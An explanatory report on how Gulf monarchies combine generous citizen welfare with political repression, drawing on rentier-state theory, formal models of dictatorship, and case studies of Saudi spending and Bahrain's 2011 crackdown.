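# Surveillance and Repression Alongside Generous Welfare in the Gulf States

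## What Gulf states give their citizens and what they withhold

The Gulf monarchies are six hereditary states on the Arabian Peninsula: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. In 1981 they formed a regional bloc, the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Oil and gas made them rich within a few decades, and their rulers spend much of the income on citizens, who receive state jobs, medical care, schooling, help with housing, and cheap fuel and power. The rulers also ban political parties and punish public criticism of themselves. Scholars have long argued over how this welfare and repression are related. Generous rulers may need less force, may use it anyway, or may find that people who live on state benefits are easier to control.

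### Six states and their oil

Companies struck oil in Bahrain in 1932, in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1938 and in Qatar in 1940. *Oil and Islam in the Gulf* (Lowi, 2024) describes how the discoveries changed local politics. Before oil, a sheikh ruled by consulting his community and depended on merchant families for money. The foreign companies, backed by their home governments, chose one prominent family in each territory, negotiated only with it and gave it a share of the sales in return for exclusive drilling rights. The ruler now had an income that merchants could not cut off, and for a long time it was in practice his personal money. Qatar's emir took the state's funds with him when he abdicated in 1949, and into the 1960s Oman's oil revenue went straight to the sultan's personal bank account.

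The same families still rule, and oil and gas still provide most government revenue. In 2018 the share was about 90 per cent in Kuwait, 83 per cent in Qatar, 78 per cent in Oman and 68 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Otherwise, the six states differ more than outsiders tend to assume. The table gives Lowi's figures, plus a last column showing each country's oil and gas rent (revenue minus the cost of production) per citizen rather than per resident.

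| | Income per resident, 2017 | Foreigners among residents, 2020 | Foreigners in the labour force, 2020 | Oil and gas rent per resident, 2020 | Oil and gas rent per citizen, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $127,602 | 88% | 95% | $16,327 | about $136,000 |
| UAE | $71,690 | 87% | 85–90% | $8,775 | about $68,000 |
| Kuwait | $66,102 | 70% | 85% | $11,310 | about $38,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | $55,650 | 39% | 58% | $4,701 | about $7,700 |
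| Oman | $41,230 | 41% | 77% | $4,432 | about $7,500 |
| Bahrain | $46,190 | 52% | 78% | $2,987 | about $6,200 |

Oil prices were very low in 2020, so the sums are smaller than in most years, and the gaps between countries matter more. A Qatari citizen's notional share was nearly eighteen times a Saudi's. *The Consequences of Resilient Rentierism in the Persian Gulf* (Kamrava, 2010) groups the countries the same way, based on government spending per citizen: Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait in a high group, and Oman, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia in a middle one. Saudi Arabia's rent per resident was higher in 1980, at about $38,800 in the same dollars, before oil prices fell and the population grew.

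The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi holds about 95 per cent of the country's petroleum, so some of the northern emirates rely on federal grants. In Bahrain, a Sunni elite governs a Shia majority, and Lowi judges that sectarian considerations largely determine who gets what.

### The idea of the rentier state

Economists call income "rent" when it comes from owning something, such as land or a mine, rather than from working or taking risks. A rentier state gets most of its income from foreign rent, such as oil sales, and little from taxing its people. *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States* (Gray 2016) credits the idea in its present sense to Hossein Mahdavy, who set it out in a 1970 essay on Iran. It became popular after Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a volume on the Arab states in 1987.

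*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a rentier state by four conditions. Rent must dominate the economy. It must come from abroad, because rent earned at home requires a domestic productive class to pay it. A small minority must generate the wealth while the rest distribute or spend it, so a country that lives off tourism does not qualify, because too many of its people work for the income. Finally, the government must be the main recipient of the rent. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed 2 or 3 per cent of their workers.

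A government in this position hardly needs to tax, and Beblawi argued that people who pay the state almost nothing demand much less of a say in running it. Luciani held that such a state needs no economic policy at all, only a policy for spending. Coercion was also part of the theory from early on. As Gray summarises the early theorists' view in *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, rent buys off most of the population and also pays for the police and security services that subdue the rest.

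Writers on the Gulf often call this exchange a bargain or a social contract in which citizens receive benefits in return for political silence. Lowi rejects this description and argues that rulers hand out goods and services to make citizens depend on them for their livelihood, and that the distribution is itself coercive. Benefits such as free clinics are consistent with both views, so it would help to know what happens to the benefits of people who speak out.

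### What a citizen receives

Kuwait was probably the first Gulf state to buy land from its leading families at prices largely unrelated to market value. Its ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, began the purchases in the early 1950s to tie these families to the new state, and Qatar and the UAE copied the scheme within a decade or two. Broader welfare followed: health care, schools, social security, roads and power, all free or nearly free to the user. Beblawi judged these services usually adequate and sometimes excellent.

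Lowi (2024), in *The State and the Political Economy of Distribution*, sorts today's benefits by who can get them. Every citizen gets free health care and subsidised household utilities. Other benefits go to particular groups, such as allowances for members of tribes and royal families or state contracts for business elites. Others are tied to particular occasions, such as grants to help men with the costs of marriage. The result is a steep hierarchy among citizens, and Lowi argues that rulers appease the groups they care about partly by leaving others lower in it.

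For many families the most valuable benefit is a government salary. Beblawi observed that almost any citizen without a business or a private employer could expect a government post, and that many office-holders saw their main duty as being at their desks during working hours. In *The Political Economy of Distribution in the Middle East*, Hertog describes most Arab economies as built on wide energy subsidies and more public employment than the state needs. The Gulf monarchies can afford more of both than their neighbours.

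Saudi Arabia, which has about 20 million citizens, began paying cash to households in 2017 through a programme called the Citizen Account. Payments depend on a family's income and size. The November 2026 payment came to 3 billion riyals ($800 million) and covered more than 9.9 million people, according to Akhbaar 24's *"حساب المواطن" يودع 3 مليارات لمستفيدي دفعة نوفمبر*. That is close to half of all citizens. The average household received 1,469 riyals (about $390), or some $80 a month for each person covered. The programme has paid out more than 296 billion riyals (about $79 billion) since its launch.

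These sums help poor families but are modest for anyone else, and they depend on the king's decision. On 25 November 2026 he extended the programme by one year, to the end of 2027 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program*, 2026). A month earlier he had ordered a further 500 riyals ($133) a month for specified state employees and retirees, and for people on social security. Alhamawi (2026), in *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures*, notes that the allowance coincides with new electricity and water rates on 1 January 2027. The state is charging more for subsidised utilities and returning part of the money as cash.

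Qatar has little need to adjust its benefits so finely. It had just over 300,000 citizens in 2017 and the highest income per head in the world. Most working Qataris hold state jobs. Citizens pay no tax on their wages and nothing for household electricity, water, state schools or state hospitals, and the government helps them build houses by providing land and cheap loans. A Saudi citizen may receive several of the same benefits, but the Saudi government has far less oil money per person and has to choose more carefully whom to pay.

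### The people outside the bargain

Nearly all of these benefits are for citizens, who make up about one in eight residents in Qatar and the UAE, fewer than one in three in Kuwait, and slightly less than half in Bahrain. Foreigners build the cities, staff the hospitals and clean the houses, but they get no Citizen Account payments, have no claim to a government job or a plot of land, and in most cases have no prospect of becoming citizens, however long they stay. The number of foreign workers in the six states rose from 1.4 million in 1975 to 4.4 million in 1985, as oil money paid for more construction than the local population could have carried out.

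A sponsorship system ties these workers to citizens. Under the version Beblawi described, the law reserved most trades and professions for nationals, so a foreigner worked under the name of a national, the *kafil* or sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds. Citizenship had become a financial asset. When the Kuwaiti government allotted shares in new companies to every citizen during a stock market boom, those who did not want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have since loosened employers' hold over migrant workers, but residence still generally depends on a job or a sponsor.

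Gulf rulers are generous only to citizens, who are a small minority in the two states with the most oil money per citizen. Excluding everyone else makes the benefits cheaper to provide and gives each citizen something to lose. Citizenship is therefore valuable, and several Gulf governments have taken it away from critics.

### What the rulers withhold

Political parties are illegal in all six states. Citizens can vote for some bodies, but they cannot remove a ruler or choose a government.

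Of the Gulf states, Kuwait came closest to giving its citizens a say in government. Its 1962 constitution provides for an elected assembly with real legislative power, and informal political blocs have campaigned for its seats. By Lowi's count, emirs dissolved the assembly eleven times between 1963 and the spring of 2023. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Qatar's citizens elected two-thirds of an advisory council in 2021, but in a November 2024 referendum they approved a return to appointment by the emir. The Saudi king appoints all 150 members of a council that can only give advice. Oman has held elections to a consultative assembly since the 1990s. Bahrain has an elected lower house and an appointed upper house. In the UAE, the rulers choose which citizens can vote for half the members of a federal advisory body.

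Citizens also lack most of the means people elsewhere use to press a government between elections. Associations need official permission, and some of the six states allow no independent trade unions. Gray found that the state restricted the media, the clergy and the merchants fairly tightly. Anyone who publicly insults the ruler risks prison in all six states, though the risk has varied a good deal by country and decade.

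### Late rentierism

By the 2000s the early theory fitted the Gulf badly. If oil money freed rulers from society, the theory could not explain why Kuwait had a combative parliament while Saudi Arabia and the UAE had almost nothing similar. Nor could it explain why governments spent the oil boom of 2003 to 2008 so much more sensibly than the booms of the 1970s. Gray proposed a revised model in *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011). According to Gray, rulers in the late rentier period, from about 1990, can still avoid democracy but cannot ignore their people, because no government is rich enough to buy unlimited repression and each needs society at least to tolerate it.

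Gray points to several pressures on Gulf governments. The Saudi population had roughly doubled since 1980, and oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level. Official unemployment was about 11 per cent around 2010, but the true figure was probably between 15 and 20 per cent or higher, and young citizens wanted managerial jobs like those their parents had held. Islamist opposition worried every ruling family. Governments responded by planning further ahead. Dubai built a trading, transport and property economy that gave its middle class new sources of easy income. The oil companies remained state-owned but were professionally run. Governments used sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment portfolios, to save for years when oil would bring in less. Rulers opened their economies to foreign trade and capital, though seldom where this would have hurt well-connected families.

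Gray cited the new, weak legislatures and the tolerance of satellite television and the internet as signs that rulers felt a need to consult. That part of his case looks weaker now that Kuwait's assembly has been suspended and Qatar's elections abolished. The part about material benefits has held up. Gulf governments announced large spending packages when uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, and in 2026 the Saudi king granted a cash allowance alongside a change in utility rates, before the new bills had arrived. Alhamawi's article in the Saudi-owned *Arab News* reports that citizens were grateful. This is weak evidence of what they think, because complaining is dangerous in Saudi Arabia, but the decision to pay suggests that someone in the government was worried about public opinion.

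In Gray's model, a responsive ruler can still be repressive. His 2016 chapter describes Gulf elites as embedded in their societies, reliant on them, and still threatened by unrest. He nonetheless expects the monarchies to remain able to both co-opt and repress their citizens as long as oil wealth and state-run business keep bringing in money.

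## What it means for generosity to replace coercion or to accompany it

Even if a ruler can afford both benefits and repression, using one may change how much he needs the other. The likely effects of lower oil prices or cheaper spyware depend on whether it does.

### Four relations

Benefits and coercion are *substitutes* if a ruler uses less of one when the other becomes cheaper or more effective. For example, a government that can read everyone's messages needs fewer make-work jobs to prevent unrest. Income alone favours neither, since a ruler can spend it on police or housing. The familiar idea that oil wealth makes rulers less repressive therefore also assumes that they would rather be liked than feared, and turn to force when they can no longer afford benefits.

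Generosity and coercion are *complements* if each makes the other more useful, so that a ruler uses more of both when either gets cheaper. Suppose the secret police can deal with a few hundred committed opponents but not with mass protests over hunger. If welfare prevents the protests, the police only have to deal with the committed opponents. A ruler who acquired better surveillance would then have a reason to spend more on welfare too.

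*Coexistence* is a looser relation. One large income pays for both generosity and coercion, and neither affects how well the other works. Capéau and Verwimp (2012) show how a single income can be split between them, in a model they compare with Rwanda under President Habyarimana (1973–1994). The state gets its income from exporting one crop. It buys the growers' loyalty through the price it pays them, and spends the gap between that price and the world price on repression. At any given world price, spending more on repression leaves less for the growers, but a higher world price can raise both.

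Finally, generosity may be a form of coercion. Firms sometimes pay "efficiency wages", which are higher than workers could earn elsewhere, so that workers have more to lose if they are dismissed. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that dictators buy loyalty in the same way. Caplan (1999), reviewing Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, explains that the method works even better for a dictator than for a firm, because people have few opportunities outside the system he controls. Someone who depends on the state for a salary, a house and their children's schooling can lose a great deal because of one remark.

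Caplan also raises a difficulty for any theory that benefits buy loyalty. If supporters and critics enjoy a benefit alike, as they would a new bridge, nobody has a selfish reason to support the politician who provided it. People may be grateful anyway, and Caplan thinks such feelings explain much of politics. But a hospital that treats every citizen, whatever they post online, can earn only goodwill, while a government job that critics lose gives people a reason to keep quiet even if they feel no goodwill.

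| | Income rises | Income falls | Surveillance gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | More benefits and less coercion, if the ruler prefers to be liked | Fewer benefits and more coercion | More coercion, and fewer benefits if the ruler wants the savings |
| Complements | More of both | Less of both | More of both |
| Coexistence | More of both | Less of both, starting with whatever is easier to cut | More surveillance, benefits unchanged |
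| Generosity as coercion | More people with more to lose, so less need for arrests | A weaker threat, unless the state cuts critics' benefits first | Benefits depend more closely on behaviour |

Researchers cannot tell from an oil boom whether generosity and coercion complement each other or merely coexist, because rulers spend more on everything in either case. A fall in the price of surveillance is a better test, and the political scientist Xu Xu has used Chinese data to study how surveillance affects welfare.

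### A worked example

Suppose that a ruler's security depends on transfers T, meaning everything the state gives its citizens, and coercion C:

security = √(T × C)

Transfers and coercion each cost 1 a unit. With 100 to spend, the ruler does best to buy 50 of each, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Security is then 50. Coercion can substitute for transfers, since 25 transfers and 100 coercion would give the same security, but at these prices that mix would cost 125.

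| | Price of coercion | Spending | Transfers | Coercion | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Budget doubles | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coercion gets cheaper, ruler wants the same security | 0.25 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Coercion gets cheaper, ruler spends the same amount | 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |

Growth in both welfare and policing does not prove that they are complements. When the budget doubles, the ruler buys twice as much of both only because there is more money, and could still replace one with the other.

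Suppose technology cuts the price of coercion to 0.25. A ruler who wants only the old security of 50 still needs T × C to equal 2,500, which is done most cheaply with 25 transfers and 100 units of coercion, for a total of 50. Welfare halves, and the ruler keeps the 50 saved. A ruler who keeps spending 100 still does best to put half into transfers, so welfare stays at 50, coercion rises to 200, and security doubles. Cheaper coercion therefore reduces welfare only if the ruler chooses to spend less overall.

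The word "complement" has caused some confusion here. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, the political scientist Johannes Gerschewski (2023) distinguishes three meanings: one thing may supply what another lacks, two things may reinforce each other, or, in the economist's sense, a fall in the price of one may lead people to buy more of the other. In the example, transfers and coercion reinforce each other. With 50 units of each, one more unit of transfers adds about 0.5 to security, but if coercion is raised to 200, it adds about 1. They are not complements in the economist's sense, because cheaper coercion never leads the ruler to spend more on transfers.

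Cheaper surveillance would lead a ruler to provide more welfare if security depended only on whichever of welfare and coercion was scarcer, so that extra policing was useless without extra welfare. If a unit of welfare cost 1 and the price of a unit of coercion fell to 0.25, a ruler with 100 to spend would buy 80 units of each, which is more welfare than before.

### Wintrobe's dictators

The example resembles a model that Wintrobe developed in the 1990s, in which a dictator produces power from loyalty and repression. *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)* (Islam and Winer, 2001) sets out the model mathematically. More loyalty or more repression increases power, but each addition adds less than the last. Each also makes the other more productive, and the dictator can keep power constant by using more of one and less of the other.

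Repression alone is not enough because a dictator cannot be sure how much support he has, and the more people fear him, the less they tell him. Wintrobe (2001) calls this the dictator's dilemma in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*. In December 1989, the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting cheers, but he was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within days.

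*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler can use resources to mobilise the security forces before the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A more repressive state needs fewer resources to do this, but its people are also more likely to feign support, so neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell whether he is popular. In a mild regime, public support is believable and the ruler can relax. In a very harsh one, he mobilises regardless, because it takes few resources. In between, a ruler with doubtful popularity may trust the apparent support, do nothing and lose power.

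The ruler in this game can also hold managed elections, which reveal some discontent. Gehlbach and colleagues find that such elections and repression are complements when a repressive apparatus is moderately hard to build, and can be substitutes when it is easy. Gulf rulers who have closed or abolished elected bodies have given up one source of information about discontent. That may be partly why reading people's phones appeals to them, although people who suspect that the state is listening will be careful about what they say in private too.

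In Wintrobe's model, loyalty is an asset that builds up over time. People supply more of it when the regime rewards them better and when the economy does well. Moderate repression also increases loyalty because it makes contact with the opposition riskier. Severe repression reduces it because people expect to lose so much to punishment that they invest less in political loyalty of any kind.

How a dictator combines generosity and coercion depends on what he wants. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, Wintrobe (1990) describes a "tinpot" as a dictator who wants to stay in office at the lowest cost and enjoy the proceeds, such as palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. A "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as possible. Wintrobe adds tyrants, who seek power without widespread loyalty, and "timocrats", or benevolent despots, who are rare because harsher rivals can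 overthrow them.

In the worked example, a tinpot would stop at a security of 50 and a totalitarian would keep spending. They also react differently to economic growth if people give the government some credit for it. The tinpot then has more loyalty than he needs and can cut both repression and the rewards he pays for support. The totalitarian can repress more before he loses too much loyalty. In a slump, the tinpot has to increase repression to survive, and by more than he cut it during the boom, because each further loss of loyalty takes more repression to replace.

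Wintrobe (1998), in a book chapter also called *The tinpot and the totalitarian*, counts the Shah of Iran, also an oil monarch but on the other side of the Gulf, among the tinpots. According to Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999), Wintrobe thought the Shah made the classic tinpot mistake of relaxing repression as the economy got worse.

Islam and Winer tested the model on 128 countries, using growth figures for 1967 to 1992 and an index of civil liberties and political rights. The relation between growth and freedom differed by type of regime. Growth reduced freedom in totalitarian regimes, as Wintrobe expected, and slumps reduced it in tinpot regimes. But in some tests growth also appeared to reduce freedom in tinpot regimes, where the model implies an increase.

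Islam and Winer could not observe what dictators wanted, so for their test they sorted countries by how free they were in 1988, calling the least free totalitarian and the middle group tinpot. A monarch with a very bad score would count as totalitarian even if he wanted only a quiet life. This weakness matters for the Gulf because whether a ruler there would use cheap surveillance to save on welfare depends on this difference in aims.

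### Legitimation

In Wintrobe's model, the ruler gains loyalty largely by paying for it. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies rest on legitimation as well as on repression and co-optation. Legitimation is the process of gaining the population's support, which may range from active consent to toleration. "Diffuse" support comes from what a regime stands for, such as religion, tradition, nationalism or a charismatic leader. People give "specific" support in return for results, such as rising incomes and public order.

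Gerschewski uses "co-optation" only for deals with elites, particularly in business and the military. In this sense, a state contract for a merchant family is co-optation, while a cash payment to millions of households is a way of gaining specific support. Writers on the Gulf often use the term for both, but the distinction is useful because a ruler can keep generals and merchants content while cutting subsidies for everyone else.

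Gerschewski classes the denial of jobs and education as low-intensity repression, along with surveillance and harassment. High-intensity repression means visible acts against large numbers of people, major organisations or well-known individuals, such as imprisoning an opposition leader. On these definitions, a state wins specific support when it grants someone a government job, and it represses when it withholds one as punishment. A theory that treats all welfare as generosity would miss this repressive use.

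Gerschewski expects the three pillars to form two stable combinations. One combines a strong ideology with harsh repression and a ruling party. In the other, the government keeps people out of politics by delivering material results, repressing quietly and tying elites to itself through patronage. He drew partly on the rentier-state literature for this depoliticised type, so the Gulf monarchies should be good examples. Harsh repression should be dangerous for them, because people who support a government for its results may turn against it if it attacks them.

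*The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* (2023) tests this on 45 autocracies in East and Southeast Asia. In a 2024 review of the book, Kurt Weyland reports that the governments that stayed stable through performance did so without hard repression. He is less sure that this shows consent. Constant pressure may leave people no choice, and a ruler may need firm support only from the officials and officers who control everyone else, because coups and elite splits bring down far more autocracies than popular uprisings do. The book's combinations of factors, including two that each fit a single country, also cover only about 70 per cent of the stability they are meant to explain. Weyland suspects that they would work less well in the Middle East.

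The Gulf is a hard test of Gerschewski's expectation that high-intensity repression will provoke a backlash, because Gulf governments can aim harsh repression at very few people. Imprisoning one prominent critic is high-intensity repression by his definition, but it may not anger a population whose salaries and services continue as before. His expectation seems most likely to hold where many citizens know a victim or can imagine becoming one.

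### The authoritarian bargain

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2007), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, built a formal model of the bargain that many writers see in the Gulf. A ruler chooses welfare w and political rights p. Each unit of welfare costs him c, which is lower when the state has plenty of money. Each unit of rights costs him k, which is higher when the opposition could make good use of them. He looks for the cheapest combination that keeps citizens from rebelling:

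minimise c × w + k × p, so long as w^α × p^(1−α) is at least what citizens expect from a revolt

Here α is the weight citizens give to welfare rather than rights. What they expect from a revolt depends on its chance of success and on the wealth they could then share out. The solution has the same form as the worked example, with rights in the place of coercion:

w ÷ p = (α ÷ (1 − α)) × (k ÷ c)

Oil money lowers c, so the ruler offers more welfare and fewer rights. A budget crisis raises c and pushes him towards less welfare and limited political reform. A stronger army lowers the chance that a revolt succeeds, so he can offer less welfare and fewer rights.

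Desai and colleagues tested these predictions on a panel of over 45 non-democracies between 1984 and 1999, estimating welfare spending and political rights together. Higher non-tax state income, their measure of rent, was associated with more welfare spending and fewer rights. Political instability was associated with more of both, while higher military spending, their measure of the capacity to repress, was associated with less of both. The main results held when they accounted for differences between monarchies and other regimes.

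The finding on military spending is weak evidence that coercion replaces generosity. Higher military spending also went with lower welfare spending in the democracies that Desai and colleagues examined for comparison, where governments do not need soldiers to prevent a revolution. Armies and hospitals may simply compete for the same budget. Military spending is also a doubtful measure of coercion in the Gulf, where rulers buy weapons to defend against neighbours and where military salaries are a benefit to the citizens who receive them.

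The bargain tended to break down in dictatorships led by serving officers and in highly repressive ones, which Desai and colleagues defined as those scoring above 3 on the five-point Political Terror Scale. Several of the expected relationships disappeared, and higher non-tax income was associated with more political rights instead of fewer. Desai and colleagues suggest that such regimes use security spending as a kind of welfare for soldiers and police. Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef (2009) found the same breakdown in a later version of *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, which used a larger panel of 80 countries from 1975 to 1999.

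This means that the trade of welfare for rights does not describe repressive rulers well, though they may still be generous. The model could not show how welfare relates to repression in any case, because its ruler has a fixed capacity to repress and never decides how much of it to use. Citizens without a vote may be policed lightly or heavily. The Gulf states could therefore fit the authoritarian bargain closely, with high benefits and few political rights, under any of the four relations between benefits and coercion.

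### Why arrests are a poor measure

Any test of these ideas needs a measure of repression, but counts of arrests, political prisoners or killings can mislead because they leave out people who are too afraid to speak. Suppose two governments each have 1,000 citizens who would like to criticise the ruler. The first does little surveillance, so 200 of them speak out, and it jails 20. The second can identify every critic, so only two speak out, and it jails both. The first has ten times as many political prisoners, but the second is more repressive, because it jails everyone who speaks out rather than 10 per cent of them, and the threat of prison keeps the other 998 quiet.

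Repression is hard to measure when it works through fear. Gerschewski's definition of repression covers threats as well as actual force, but a threat that works produces no prisoner and often no report. The Political Terror Scale draws on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which depend on witnesses willing to talk. Protest counts have a similar flaw, because an absence of protest may reflect either satisfaction or fear. Surveys do not solve the problem if people are afraid to answer honestly.

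This makes the four relations hard to tell apart. Suppose a Gulf government's oil income rises, it hires more citizens and arrests fall. The published figures would be the same under two different explanations. The new employees may be content, leaving the government with less use for force, which would make benefits and coercion substitutes. Or they may be afraid of losing their jobs, which would make the benefits themselves a form of coercion.

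Measuring capacity instead of arrests helps only in part. Desai and colleagues note that the capacity to repress is not associated with how much repression non-democratic governments carry out, so one cannot tell from a large security budget how a ruler uses it. Better indicators are the kinds of speech the law forbids, how easily the state can identify critics, and how likely it is to punish those it identifies. The treatment of people who speak out also matters, particularly whether they lose their jobs, benefits or nationality as well as their freedom.

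## Spending and crackdown in 2011, and austerity after 2014

In early 2011 protesters drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and unrest spread to the Gulf. The Gulf's rulers faced a serious threat, but they had plenty of money because oil was selling for around $100 a barrel or more. The price began to fall in mid-2014 and was below $30 by January 2016, which left them with much less. If generosity simply replaced coercion, we would expect them to have bought off the protesters in 2011 and turned to force after 2014.

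### Saudi Arabia in February and March 2011

King Abdullah returned to Riyadh on 23 February 2011 after three months of medical treatment abroad. Within hours he issued 19 orders worth 135 billion riyals, or about $36 billion (some reports say $37 billion). According to MEED's *Returning king announces massive handouts as protests engulf Arab world*, the orders made a temporary 15 per cent rise in government salaries permanent, created a one-year unemployment benefit and wrote off the loans of prisoners and of people who had died. At the end of 2009, some 27 per cent of Saudis under 30 were out of work. Activists were using Facebook to plan a "day of rage" for 11 March, and their group gained more than 30,000 supporters.

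In early March 2011, the Saudi Interior Ministry banned protests, and a religious decree also forbade them. Police were out in force on the day of the planned protest in Riyadh, and it did not happen. MEED (2011), in a running log of the unrest, attributed this to the police and the decree. BESA Center's *Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, and the “Day of Rage” That Wasn’t* adds that Saudis had no tradition of mass political activity.

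A week later, on 18 March, the king thanked his people in a three-minute speech, after which newsreaders read out a second, larger set of decrees, worth $93 billion by most reports. The decrees, as listed in Arab News, gave state employees two months' extra salary and a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals ($800) a month, and promised the unemployed 2,000 riyals a month. They also set aside 250 billion riyals to build 500,000 homes and created 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, which had just banned protests.

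Those jobs served as both welfare and policing. The National's *Saudi king promises reforms, wage increases and anti-corruption panel* pointed out that they would employ large numbers of jobless young men and also make it easier to suppress protests. Such spending is hard to fit into theories that assign separate costs to transfers and coercion, because the same salary pays for both. Other items in the decrees were similar. Every member of the armed forces moved up a pay grade, the religious police got 200 million riyals for new offices, and the king ordered the media not to criticise religious leaders.

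He made almost no political concessions. When demonstrators gathered outside the Interior Ministry on 20 March to demand the release of political prisoners, police arrested at least 15 of them. Three days later the government announced municipal elections in which women could not vote.

Other Gulf governments also spent more. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, cites a Merrill Lynch estimate of $150 billion in new social spending across the region by the autumn of 2011. The two Saudi packages made up about $130 billion of this. *Arab News* valued the March decrees alone at $133 billion, but that figure probably includes February's package. Qatar announced $8 billion in higher pay and benefits for soldiers and state employees, and Abu Dhabi nearly $2 billion in housing loans. Kuwait gave every citizen $3,500 in cash and a year of free basic food. These are announced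 sums, and some would take years to spend because the Saudi plans included building half a million homes.

Almost nobody had protested in Qatar, so the pay rises there look more like an attempt to prevent protests than a response to them. In Saudi Arabia it is impossible to tell how much the money helped, because the king used payments, police and clerics within a few weeks of each other. Bahrain's ruler offered money before the protests began, which makes it easier to see whether money alone was enough to prevent them.

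### Bahrain's uprising

On 11 or 12 February 2011 King Hamad granted every Bahraini family 1,000 dinars ($2,650), officially to mark ten years since voters had approved a reform charter. Al Arabiya's *Bahrain's king gives out cash ahead of protests* described the gift as the latest of several concessions, including higher social spending and an offer to release some detained minors. The demonstrations that activists had called for 14 February went ahead anyway. In MEED's *Social unrest hits the Gulf*, a protester named Mohamed Khalid said, "This is not about money", though he asked for jobs as well as rights and freedom.

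The fullest account of what followed is the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011). The king set up the commission, so its findings against his security forces have some credibility. It cites an estimate that more than 6,000 people joined 55 protests on the first day. They wanted constitutional reform, more say in government, action against corruption and fairer access to economic opportunities, though few called for an end to the monarchy. They also wanted the state to stop naturalising foreigners for political reasons, a practice many Bahrainis saw as a way of adding Sunnis to a mostly Shia population.

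That evening police shot a man dead, and the next morning they killed a mourner at his funeral procession. Crowds then occupied a large roundabout in the capital, Manama, and by late on 16 February they reportedly numbered more than 12,000. At about three the next morning police cleared the roundabout, fatally wounding four people. The commission found that the first two deaths greatly increased the number of protesters, and that the protesters' demands hardened after police cleared the roundabout.

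For the next three weeks the government tried concessions. It reopened the roundabout, pardoned many political prisoners and dismissed four ministers, while the crown prince discussed a stronger parliament with the opposition. The commission recorded no deaths in this period. The protests still grew, and in *Resilient Royals*, Yom and Gause (2012) put the largest February crowds at well over 100,000, in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens.

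The talks failed in March. Sunnis and Shia fought in several places, mobs attacked South Asian workers, three opposition groups called for a republic, and demonstrators blocked the main highway through Manama. On 14 March a Saudi-led force of around 1,500 soldiers and police began crossing the causeway from Saudi Arabia. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for good on 16 March. Bassiouni and colleagues found no evidence that the foreign troops had abused anyone or taken part in riot control. Yom and Gause argue that the troops' presence still deterred new protests and freed Bahrain's own forces to hunt down leading dissidents.

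Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, reprinted the commission's general findings. The commission linked 35 deaths between 14 February and 15 April to the unrest. It held the security forces responsible for killing 19 civilians and could not say who had killed another nine. Five of the dead were police or soldiers. The authorities arrested 2,929 people under the emergency decree and released 2,178 of them without charge. The commission concluded that interrogators had systematically mistreated detainees, in many cases by torturing them. All but nine of the 559 people who complained of mistreatment were Shia.

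Special courts, each with one military and two civilian judges, tried many of those arrested. One convicted 20 medical staff after ruling that it could consider confessions that the defendants said interrogators had obtained by torture. A military tribunal also tried 21 senior opposition leaders. In February the government had tried to calm people by giving every family money, but within months ministries and companies dismissed 4,539 people for joining or supporting strikes. Most of the public employees among them had their jobs back by November. The state later used commercial spyware against activists.

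Bahrain could not easily have paid for all this alone. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE pledged $20 billion to Bahrain and Oman, which Yom and Gause note was about three times Bahrain's state budget. Bahrain's richer neighbours thus sent it troops and promised it money for welfare. Yom and Gause add that reliable allies make repression less risky, because a ruler need not fear that foreign governments will punish him for it, and the United States barely criticised the crackdown.

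### Why the benefits failed to prevent dissent

For the doctoral thesis *Slick operators*, the political scientist Jessie Moritz interviewed citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman about their politics after 2011. The fieldwork took seven months between June 2013 and February 2014, in the Gulf and among Gulf citizens in Britain. Interviewees included royals, elected representatives, young entrepreneurs and demonstrators. Demonstrators generally explained themselves in terms of political rights and holding the state to account, or, in Oman and Qatar, reform being good for the country, rather than material interests. Loyalists also said little about benefits. They said that the rulers listened, and most felt that they shared an identity with the rulers.

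*Reformers and the Rentier State* (2018), based on 135 interviews, finds that ideology or repression could outweigh the material reasons for staying out of politics. The finding on repression fits what happened in Bahrain, where police killings of protesters drew more people into the streets. Gerschewski also expects this kind of backlash when a regime that relies on material results starts using harsh force.

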